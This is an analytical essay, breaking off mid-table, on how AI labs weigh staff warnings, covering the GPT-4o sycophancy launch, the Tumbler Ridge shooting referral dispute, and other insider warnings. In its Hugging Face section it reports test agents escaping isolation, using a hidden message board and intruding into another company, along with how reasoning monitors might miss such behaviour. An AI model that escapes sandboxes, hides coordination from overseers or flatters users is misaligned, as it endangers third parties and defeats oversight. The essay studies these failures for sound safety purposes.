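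Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, along with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions the company called "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to a new version and an old one.

The automated tests generally looked good and users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not named sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which later caused the trouble. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it.

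OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update to users on 24 and 25 April, and its account doesn't name who made the decision. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and described the launch as "the wrong call".

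The A/B test was poor evidence against the testers' concerns because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. If flattering and non-flattering updates each do well in such a test nine times in ten, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a good result is no reason to think that a model doesn't flatter people. OpenAI had also used the same kind of feedback to train the model and then to judge it.

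The testers' unease was also weak evidence, but the good results did little to offset it. If one update in ten is faulty, and testers are three times as likely to feel uneasy about a faulty update as about a sound one, a quarter of the updates that worry them will be faulty. Holding those updates back would be worthwhile if releasing a faulty one did more than four times as much harm as a delay. These figures are invented, and the real ones may support the testers much less. Their unease would be no evidence of a fault if they had said the same about every earlier update.

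OpenAI could withdraw an update within days, which favoured launching because it limited the harm if the testers were right. But the company had options short of cancelling the update. A vague feeling, like a nurse's worry about a patient, naturally calls for a second look. Managers could have asked the testers to collect the answers that bothered them and show them to someone else. A few dozen examples might have revealed the flattery, and staff could then have tested for it directly.

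The testers deserve credit for noticing a problem that every formal test had missed, but they did not predict how it would affect users. Their impression hardly counts as a correct warning, because a feeling that something is off would fit almost any fault found later.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and users liked the model. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned to let volunteers try models early, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders will find the first promise hard to check, because they may never learn that OpenAI delayed a launch over its testers' unease.

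### The Tumbler Ridge shooter's account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the chats, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. The Next Web (2026) reported that the employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others".

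OpenAI's leaders decided not to call the police. They judged that the chats did not meet the company's standard for doing so, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI banned the account, but the user opened another, which the company did not discover until after the attack.

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. The attack injured about two dozen others. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the community for not alerting the police.

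People disagree about who made the decision. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026, and people who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints in September. The September complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. They also allege that the department in charge of public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators and that Altman approved the decision. One complaint makes this allegation "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but does not claim first-hand knowledge.

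Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the investigators report to him, that Lehane had no part in the original decision, and that public relations play no role in such cases. Outsiders can't easily check either account against the chats. British Columbia has sued OpenAI too, and its attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

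### Whether OpenAI set its threshold too high

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's reasons in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning in what they could see at the time, and that OpenAI had to protect the privacy of the vast majority of users, who do nothing wrong. People also write about violence for fiction, to understand the news or out of anger. A needless police visit can terrify them and their families, and occasionally turns dangerous.

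The attack came eight months after the chats, so the leaders may have been right that it was not imminent. But under the standard, OpenAI had no reason to report a real threat that was still months away.

Suppose a police visit would prevent half of planned attacks, and that stopping one attack is worth the harm of 1,000 needless visits. Calling the police would then be justified whenever the chance of an attack was above 1 in 500, or 0.2%, even though almost all the calls would be false alarms. The threshold would be higher if needless visits were more harmful or if the police rarely prevented attacks. But a rule that requires a credible and imminent risk probably sets the threshold much higher than 0.2%.

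The employees who wanted to call the police described the danger in nearly the same words as the company's standard. They may have thought an attack was more likely than the leaders did, or the two groups may have agreed on the likelihood but disagreed about how much risk the standard required. They could have found out which if each person had written down a probability before the decision. Estimates as far apart as 0.1% and 10% would have been a reason to reread the chats, while agreement on 1% would have shown that the dispute was about the threshold.

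OpenAI also judged the chats without knowing what else the user was doing. The Decoder reported that she had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. The police could have looked for other evidence, such as whether she had access to guns. This is an argument for a lower threshold for alerting the police when a company can see only part of a person's behaviour.

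O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, she said, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June. The company also agreed to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use.

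The letter, dated 16 days after the attack, says work on the new criteria took place "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened its rules before the shooting. If it did, rechecking the accounts it had recently banned for violence might have led it to report this one in time. O'Leary did not mention any such check.

By April 2026 the review had several stages, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour, and can dismiss the case, pass it on or ban the user. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI still tells the police only when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk, but it has changed how staff interpret those words.

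### OpenAI's 200 police referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not report how many conversations the referrals came from or how many referrals led to arrests.

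The company supported its claim with links to two news reports. One was about a Florida cyberstalking case, and the other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

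If he spent 54 days in custody before 13 August, his detention began around 20 June. OpenAI must have made that referral before the third quarter, so it is probably not one of the 200. The referral may well have saved a child's life, but it also shows how badly a referral could harm someone who turned out to be innocent.

One attack is not enough to show how accurate the employees' warnings were. Suppose that OpenAI's reviewers wanted to call the police about ten accounts that year, and only this user went on to attack anyone. One in ten of their warnings would have been right, far above the 0.2% threshold in the earlier example. If they had wanted to call about 5,000 accounts, the share would be 0.02%, a tenth of the threshold. To find out which is closer to the truth, OpenAI would need figures on similar accounts whose users did not become violent. It would also need to know how many users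 whose chats worried nobody later became violent.

Counting referrals to police doesn't solve this. A referral is a warning that was heeded, and a user who then harms nobody may never have had a plan. Police could at least record whether they found weapons, written plans or a specific target. Such findings are far more common than attacks and would help show whether the concern was justified.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo noted that the company had not committed to publishing any particular figures.

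### Signals before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Staff had seen agents break both limits weeks earlier, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describe.

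| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Heavy activity by agents had put an internal service out of action the day before | The security team repaired it, and testing resumed |
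| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the tests and traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents |

The leaders handling the incident on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. At least two groups of their colleagues had already seen agents using the board. The repair happened to wipe it, but agents had built another by 8 July, and three days later they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

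OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only a week after the worst of the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. It then publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

The warning signs in this case were scattered, and there was no lone dissenter for managers to overrule. In the published accounts, nobody warned that the tests were about to endanger another company. Staff saw agents doing things they shouldn't, but some alarming activity was normal because agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for security flaws. That may be why the on-call staff let the test continue.

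Three teams can each have weak evidence of danger that would be strong if combined. Suppose 1% of tests get dangerously out of control, and each of three signals is five times as likely in those tests as in others. A team that sees one signal would put the danger at about 5%. Someone who knew about all three would multiply the odds of 1 to 99 by 5 three times, which gives 125 to 99, or about 56%. If the lab stops tests when the danger exceeds 10%, each team would let the test run, but someone who knew about all three signals would stop it.

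That calculation treats the signals as independent, but they weren't, because staff had seen the message board in both May and June. The combined evidence was therefore weaker than the example suggests. But the second sighting showed that the agents were still using the board a month later.

OpenAI judged its own staff slightly differently in two documents. In the technical report that Axios quoted, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the accompanying blog post it wrote that they "should have". OpenAI wrote both statements after it knew the outcome and which of the many alerts from those weeks mattered.

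No outside organisation has checked this part of the story. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but Forlini reported that OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July. The sightings in May, the decision of 27 June and the repair of 5 July all came before that period. OpenAI has said it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signals.

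### What OpenAI changed after the intrusion

The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reported that the company paused new models' reinforcement learning, the rating-based stage of training. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI also promised clearer rules about when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Software that reads a model's written reasoning now pages researchers and security engineers when it detects dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

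The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch, since OpenAI's staff must now show that a test is safe if they want it to continue. The rule is suitable because pausing a test usually loses some time and computing power, while letting it run could harm people outside the company.

OpenAI's monitoring could still fail if it produces too many false alerts. Engineers who are paged many times a day may start dismissing alerts as false, as hospital staff do with alarms from patient monitors. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had used its investigation to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the next incident may be harder to catch. It also gave no figure for how many false alerts the same settings would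 produce.

The deadline applies to automated alerts. An employee who notices something odd, as the team did in late May, must rely on the new escalation rules, for which OpenAI gave no deadline. Faster alerts might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the security tool worked and people decided to carry on. Under the new rule, they would have had to justify that decision within half an hour.

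### How the failures differed

The remedy for one of these failures would have done little to prevent the others. Before the GPT-4o launch, decision-makers knew that some testers were uneasy, but gave more weight to measurements that could not detect the fault. They needed to ask what those measurements would have shown if the testers were right. OpenAI's leaders also knew what worried the employees who had read the Tumbler Ridge chats, so better communication would not have helped if they wanted more proof before calling the police. The leaders handling the outage on 5 July never got the information that would have mattered, so lowering their threshold for stopping a test might have made no difference.

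A more specific warning did not guarantee that OpenAI's leaders would act on it. The testers could say only that GPT-4o felt off. Leaders turned down the employees who wanted to call the police, even though those employees could point to a particular user, a kind of violence and the user's own words.

All three episodes became public because something went wrong, so they don't show how often OpenAI ignores correct warnings or how often it rightly ignores mistaken ones. There is also little reason to think such problems are unique to OpenAI. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

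OpenAI could learn how far to trust some of these warnings much sooner than others. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, so it would take many years of recording testers' unease to estimate a reliable likelihood ratio. OpenAI makes more than 200 referrals a quarter, so within a year it could ask the police what they found in about 800 cases. Automated alerts are probably even more common, and engineers can often determine within hours whether one was false. To learn anything about its staff's judgement, though, OpenAI would also have to follow up a sample of cases where someone wanted to call the police or stop a test and a manager refused.

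## Warnings from AI lab staff that no event has yet tested

The three OpenAI episodes ended in events that showed how justified the employees' worries were. No such event has tested the main claims of Blake Lemoine, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon. Lemoine told colleagues at Google in 2022 that one of its chatbots might be sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences. Kokotajlo and Coxon warned that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Some of their smaller claims can already be checked.

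### Blake Lemoine's claim about LaMDA

Lemoine was a software engineer in a Google group that tested chatbots for hate speech and other toxic behaviour. The chatbots ran on a language model called LaMDA, and according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, the testing persuaded him that the model was self-aware. He and a collaborator set out his evidence, an interview with LaMDA, in an internal memo. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine presented replies in which LaMDA described itself as a person, said its feelings included joy and loneliness, and compared being turned off to death.

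The two had assembled the interview from nine chats over two days in March 2022. They reordered some exchanges and reworded some of their own questions, but they marked the rewordings and linked to the full transcripts. Colleagues could therefore confirm what LaMDA had written, though they had no way to confirm that it felt anything.

LaMDA had learned from text written by people, who often write about joy, loneliness and death. It would probably have produced such answers whether or not it was sentient. If a sentient model would give them 95% of the time and a non-sentient one 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06. Someone who had put the chance of sentience at 10% should raise it to about 10.5%.

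Lemoine's questions weakened the evidence further. He asked LaMDA whether he was right to assume it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and later told it he wanted "to convince more engineers that you are a person". He could have asked the same model, just as encouragingly, to explain why it was not sentient. If it had agreed to that too, the interview would have been very little evidence of sentience.

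Some of LaMDA's replies were plainly untrue. It said that spending time with friends and family gave it pleasure, and Lemoine noted that it often described doing things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom. These false replies make its descriptions of its feelings unreliable, but they don't show that it had no feelings.

Google rejected Lemoine's claim, but neither had an agreed test for sentience. During the chats, his collaborator admitted that no conclusive test existed, and their memo cited the philosopher John Searle's view that the field was "pre-theoretic". By Lemoine's account, repeated in *artificial intelligence bot had become sentient*, Google put him on paid leave for sharing confidential information about the project. Breaking a confidentiality rule has no bearing on whether a chatbot has feelings. Fortune (2023) reported that Google fired him soon after he made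 his claim public. When Futurism interviewed him later, he still thought some AI systems were sentient.

Critics quoted in ZDNet's *Sentient?* worried about "the seductiveness of bots that simulate human consciousness". If such bots persuade many people, warnings like Lemoine's will be common even if no chatbot is sentient. But his memo also claimed, more modestly, that Google could not tell whether it had built a sentient system and ought to study the question. The company could have accepted this claim while rejecting everything he inferred from the interview.

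### Daniel Kokotajlo and the exit agreements

Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left. By refusing, he risked losing about $2 million of equity, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who raise concerns about AI companies. He later signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter with other current and former AI lab staff, which argued that employees should be free to speak publicly about the risks of AI.

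His claim that OpenAI used restrictive exit agreements proved correct, and it was easy to check because former employees had copies. The number of people the agreements covered is less certain. AIWI cites a post on the web forum LessWrong that put it at more than 500, all barred for life from criticising the company under threat of losing equity they had already earned.

Agreements that take away former employees' equity if they speak out make their silence a poor sign that a company is safe. Suppose half of those with serious concerns would normally speak out, but only one in 100 would do so if it cost them their equity. A former employee who stays silent under the agreement is then almost as likely to have serious concerns as the average former employee.

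Kokotajlo was right about the agreements, but that adds little support to his forecasts of catastrophe, just as exposing Madoff added little support to Markopolos's figures for General Electric. A change in the law would not test Kokotajlo's forecasts either. AIWI notes that later American legislation on AI whistleblowers addressed concerns he had helped to raise, but that his direct influence on it is unknown.

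### What Jacob Coxon said about Anthropic

Coxon worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He resigned on 8 September 2026, writing on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure to compete, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that he had not called it fake.

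Jacob Coxon had already taken his concerns to his bosses, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). He considered moving into safety work but decided against it because even that, at Anthropic, "felt like being complicit in the race". But he told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he feared it would start to "skip steps in the oversight process".

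Several colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

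The technology blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic's official statement cited "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called talk of "armageddon" irresponsible.

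Coxon was therefore not alone in warning about the danger. He and Amodei disagreed more about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. Amodei also wanted the industry to slow down, but he ruled out halting training. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him saying that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk".

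Two people can agree that the risk is 10% and still disagree about whether Anthropic should stop. One might think a halt by Anthropic alone would lower the risk to 9.9%, while the other thinks it would raise the risk to 10.1% because a less careful company would take the lead. Coxon's resignation is not evidence for either estimate, and neither estimate applies to a ban covering every company.

### What his colleagues' agreement is worth

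Coxon's claim about what AI researchers believe has held up well, since Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names. Their confirmation does not show that the belief is correct. Lab staff have seen models that the public has not, so their fear deserves some weight. But it is weaker evidence than the number of worried people suggests, because their views are not independent. People who already fear AI are more likely to choose jobs in alignment, and Kokotajlo had encouraged Coxon to resign.

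A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts reached a broader group of machine learning researchers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When asked specifically about this happening because people lost control of AI, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first. The researchers evidently had no firm estimate in mind.

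The size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his warning more credible. By 13 September his first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the response to an "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

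### What giving up money shows

Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he kept none of it. Economists call such an act a costly signal. It is evidence of sincerity because someone who was pretending would be less willing to give up the equity. Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them. Coxon no longer had equity that would gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

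If people who sincerely fear extinction are ten times as likely to leave before their equity vests as people who are pretending, Coxon's leaving is strong evidence that he meant what he wrote. But it is evidence that AI is dangerous only if researchers are more likely to leave this way when the danger is real. If the arguments for catastrophe are persuasive but wrong, sincere people will give up their equity anyway. William LeMessurier disclosed a weakness in his own tower when he had strong reasons to keep quiet, and he still probably overstated the danger from diagonal winds.

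Speaking out can also bring rewards. Of the six named whistleblowers in a collection that AIWI published, three founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account. Most of the others suffered for it. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

Staff who stay have money at stake too. Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Employees waiting for their equity to vest have a reason not to frighten investors, and perhaps to persuade themselves that the danger is manageable. But if the critics are right that frightening talk raises valuations, the same employees have a reason to exaggerate. It is therefore hard to infer from their financial interest which way their statements are biased.

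Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence deserves more weight than his 10% estimate. It describes the current state of work he leads, and it is awkward to admit before a share sale.

Resignations can also make a company's staff look less worried than they were. If 20 of 100 employees are very worried and 10 of them leave, the worried share of those who remain falls from 20% to 11%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

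### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's 22 cases

AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety and published 22 of them, six from named people and 16 from anonymous insiders who spoke to journalists. All six named people tried to raise their concerns internally before going outside the company, and in each of their cases the company changed something. OpenAI accounted for six of the anonymous cases and Elon Musk's xAI for five.

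Many of the claims concerned documents or past events, so investigators with access to a company's records could confirm or refute them without waiting for a catastrophe. Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook research on the harm its products caused. Anonymous insiders reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released.

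The collection cannot show how often AI whistleblowers are right. Even if all 22 published warnings were correct, the share of correct warnings among the 70 reviewed cases could be anywhere from 31%, if all the others were wrong, to 100%. If some of the 22 were wrong, the share could be below 31%. The 70 cases also leave out concerns that never reached the public.

AIWI also wants to encourage insiders to come forward, so it has a reason to choose cases where speaking up made a difference. A company may change a policy because of bad publicity even if the accusation was exaggerated. The group relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them. The collection is more useful for learning what insiders complain about and what happens to them than for estimating a base rate.

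### Turning a broad warning into a testable one

Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly test Hubinger's estimate, just as one safe flight hardly tested the estimates for Artemis II. If AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to check the estimate. His estimate also covers a longer period than Coxon's warning, which concerned the end of this decade, so one could come true without the other.

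Coxon's fear that Anthropic will skip oversight steps is much easier to test. He could predict, for example, that by 8 September 2027 Anthropic will release a major model without completing a safety test that its written policy requires. The prediction should refer to the policy as it stood when he resigned, because otherwise the company could avoid breaking the rule by deleting it. It should also specify whether testing an earlier version of the model counts, given what insiders reported about OpenAI. An outside reviewer with access to the test records would decide whether the prediction had come true.

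Suppose someone who shares Coxon's view of the race thinks there is a 60% chance that the company will skip a test, and someone who trusts Anthropic's oversight thinks there is a 10% chance. A manager who considered the two views equally likely would give Coxon's view a probability of 86% if the company skipped a test, and 31% if it did not. The manager would learn far more from either result than from another year without a catastrophe.

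A skipped test would support Coxon's claim that competition weakens oversight, but not yet his claim that the result could be extinction. The second claim depends on further steps, such as a dangerous model getting past the remaining checks and nobody managing to stop it. Each step needs its own prediction, and the last ones may be untestable until it is too late to act on the answer.

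## Which features separate the right warnings from the wrong ones

A manager with a launch next week has to judge a warning by what is visible now and can't wait a year to check it, as an outside reviewer could with a prediction like Jacob Coxon's. Several writers have proposed lists of signs to look for, drawn from disasters, philosophy and forecasting research.

### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandra coefficient

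Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R.P. Eddy, who runs a business intelligence firm, call an expert whose correct warning goes unheeded a Cassandra in their 2017 book *Warnings*, after the Greek princess whose true prophecies no one believed. Their list, the "Cassandra coefficient", has 24 factors in four groups, and the user scores each group as high, medium, low or absent, according to The Washington Times (2017).

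| Group | Typical questions |
|---|---|
| The warning | Has nothing like this happened before? Does the danger seem too large or outlandish to take seriously? |
| The decision-makers | Is nobody clearly responsible? Do they have other priorities, or lack the expertise to follow the evidence? |
| The warner | Is this a recognised expert who relies on data and feels a duty to speak out? |
| The critics | Do they dispute the data, or reject the warning out of hand? Is someone paying them? |

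Clarke told Big Think that the person giving the warning matters most. In his experience, Cassandras usually run the programme that collects the data, and have never predicted a disaster before. MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* quotes him saying that Cassandras also give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong.

Clarke and Eddy built the list largely from people who were ignored and later vindicated, such as those who foresaw the flooding of New Orleans, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the collapse of Madoff's fund. Like other disaster histories, these cases don't show how common the same traits are among people who were wrong. When Clarke summarised the argument in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, a reader replied that anyone could predict a slump in every major city and be right about a few.

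The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* made a similar objection from experience. The reviewer, who picks shares for a living, wrote that thousands of competent people warn about particular companies, and that the correct warnings look too much like the mistaken ones to be worth following. The reviewer also noted that the book gives little space to failed warnings, such as predictions of mass famine in the 1970s.

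Studying only people who were ignored can also exaggerate how common a trait is among people who are right. Suppose 100 people give correct warnings, 50 of them politely and 50 abrasively, and managers act on 80% of the polite warnings and 40% of the abrasive ones. Of the 40 people whom managers ignore, 30 will be abrasive. A researcher who studied only those 40 might conclude that most people who give correct warnings are abrasive, although only half of the original 100 were. An off-putting personality is one of the 24 factors. Clarke's explanation is that people become more strident because nobody listens, which could happen just as easily to someone who is wrong.

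Many of the other factors also help explain why managers ignore a warning but don't help show whether it is correct. *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (Garber, 2017) lists several, including divided responsibility, a crowded agenda and managers who can't understand the data. A false warning would meet the same obstacles, so a high score for the decision-makers is a good reason to check that somebody has read the warning properly, but it isn't evidence that the warning is correct.

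Clarke and Eddy's scheme also relies on an analyst's judgement and has no formula for combining the scores. When Bayesian Investor's reviewer applied it to the warnings about Madoff, the warner scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low. The reviewer concluded that the scheme would have given those warnings fairly low priority, but expected Clarke and Eddy to disagree with some of the scores.

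### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other, when there is no time for the novice to become an expert. Managers are often in this position when their specialists disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
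- whether additional experts agree;
- credentials and other experts' opinions of the two rivals;
- each expert's interests and biases;
- each expert's track record.

Goldman thought the track record might be the best of these. Novices can use it because a question that only experts can answer today may be easy for anyone to answer later. In his example, an ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who warns of a rare catastrophe has seldom made many predictions of that kind, so a manager may have to look at their record on smaller ones, such as how the next test will turn out.

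Arguments are harder to use, because a novice often can't tell whether the technical claims are true. But a novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman considered this a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign that the first expert knows more. He put much less trust in quick, fluent answers, which a well-coached witness can give without knowing the subject.

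His most useful result concerns agreement. Suppose engineer A gives a warning and engineer B supports it. B's support multiplies the odds that the warning is right by

P(B agrees | A warns and is right) / P(B agrees | A warns and is wrong).

If B always supports A's warnings, the probability of support is 1 whether A is right or wrong, so B's support adds no evidence. The same is true if B supports 80% of A's warnings regardless of whether they are right. But if B runs a separate test and supports 80% of A's right warnings and 20% of the wrong ones, B's support multiplies the odds that A is right by four. That makes it stronger evidence than support from ten colleagues who take A's word for it.

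A second person can check a warning independently by doing a separate experiment, or by listening to the first person's reasons and looking hard for flaws the first person missed. Alan Davenport's team confirmed William LeMessurier's 40% figure for the Citicorp tower, but only "in theory", so their agreement gave little protection against a mistake in the theory. Danny Olivas began with much the same worries as Charles Camarda about the Artemis II heat shield and had independent tests done, so his change of mind was much more informative.

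The same calculation applies to the majority. If 30 colleagues think a launch is safe because they have all read the same reassuring analysis, a manager should count that analysis once.

In discussing interests, Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies paid for by non-profit organisations and 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund the more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove that their researchers were biased. It still suggests caution about reassurance from a team that wants to launch its own product, although most discussions of motive consider only the person giving the warning.

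*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that a novice can't expect to settle the technical question directly, but argues for giving up the search for a general way to pick the right expert. Managers have an advantage over Goldman's novice, though, because they can order a test or demand to see the data.

### When experts' judgements of risk deserve extra weight

Safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander reviewed research from several fields on whether experts can judge the risk of major accidents. Their paper, *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), concluded that experts plausibly deserve extra weight, but "only for well understood local causal mechanisms". An engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold a known load, but nobody can list everything that might affect how governments will respond to climate change.

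Experts might forecast better than other people because they have private information, understand the causes better or are better at forecasting in general. All three advantages are weakest when there is little relevant history and nobody understands the causes well. Many disputed warnings, including those about advanced AI, are made under these conditions.

Even favourable conditions may give experts only a small advantage. In one experiment, insurance underwriters, who dealt with death rates in their jobs, estimated them only slightly better than lay people did. Other research found that experts gave narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate. But the evidence against experts is also limited. Rae and Alexander cite a review of eight other comparisons, none of which measured whose estimates were closer to the truth.

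Researchers found no support for the idea that authority or a job title makes someone better at forecasting risk. That counts equally against deferring to a distinguished critic and to the senior managers who disagree. Confidence is also an unreliable guide. The most confident person is usually right on questions that most people get right, but the least confident person is more likely to be right on questions that most people get wrong, and nobody can know beforehand which kind they face.

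Rae and Alexander recommend averaging several people's estimates. If the true risk is 10% and two experts say 2% and 14%, their average of 8% is off by 2 points, while their individual estimates are off by 6 points on average. But Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that experts' percentage errors had very fat tails. A few errors were enormous, which can make averages unstable. When only one person raises a warning, the average may depend almost entirely on that person's estimate. If nine engineers put the risk at 1% and one puts it at 60%, the average is 6.9%, but the manager still needs to find out what the tenth engineer knows or has got wrong.

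### Eight warnings compared

The table compares four warnings that were right with four that have mostly not been borne out. The right ones are Roger Boisjoly's about the Challenger O-rings, David Graham's about Vioxx, Harry Markopolos's about Madoff and Richard Bowen's about Citigroup's mortgages. The others are Camarda's about Artemis II, LeMessurier's about diagonal winds on the Citicorp tower, Graham's about Crestor and Markopolos's about General Electric (GE). The table leaves out Michael Peck, Blake Lemoine and Coxon because nobody yet knows whether their main fears were justified.

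| Feature | Right warnings that had it | Wrong warnings that had it | More common in right warnings? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the evidence | O-rings, Vioxx, Citigroup | Artemis II, Citicorp tower, Crestor | No sign of it | Cases; hotline data favour second-hand reports |
| Measured data | All four | Artemis II | Probably | Cases |
| Stated mechanism | All four | Artemis II, Citicorp tower, GE | Little difference | Cases |
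| Stated condition for harm | O-rings, Vioxx | Citicorp tower | Unclear | Cases |
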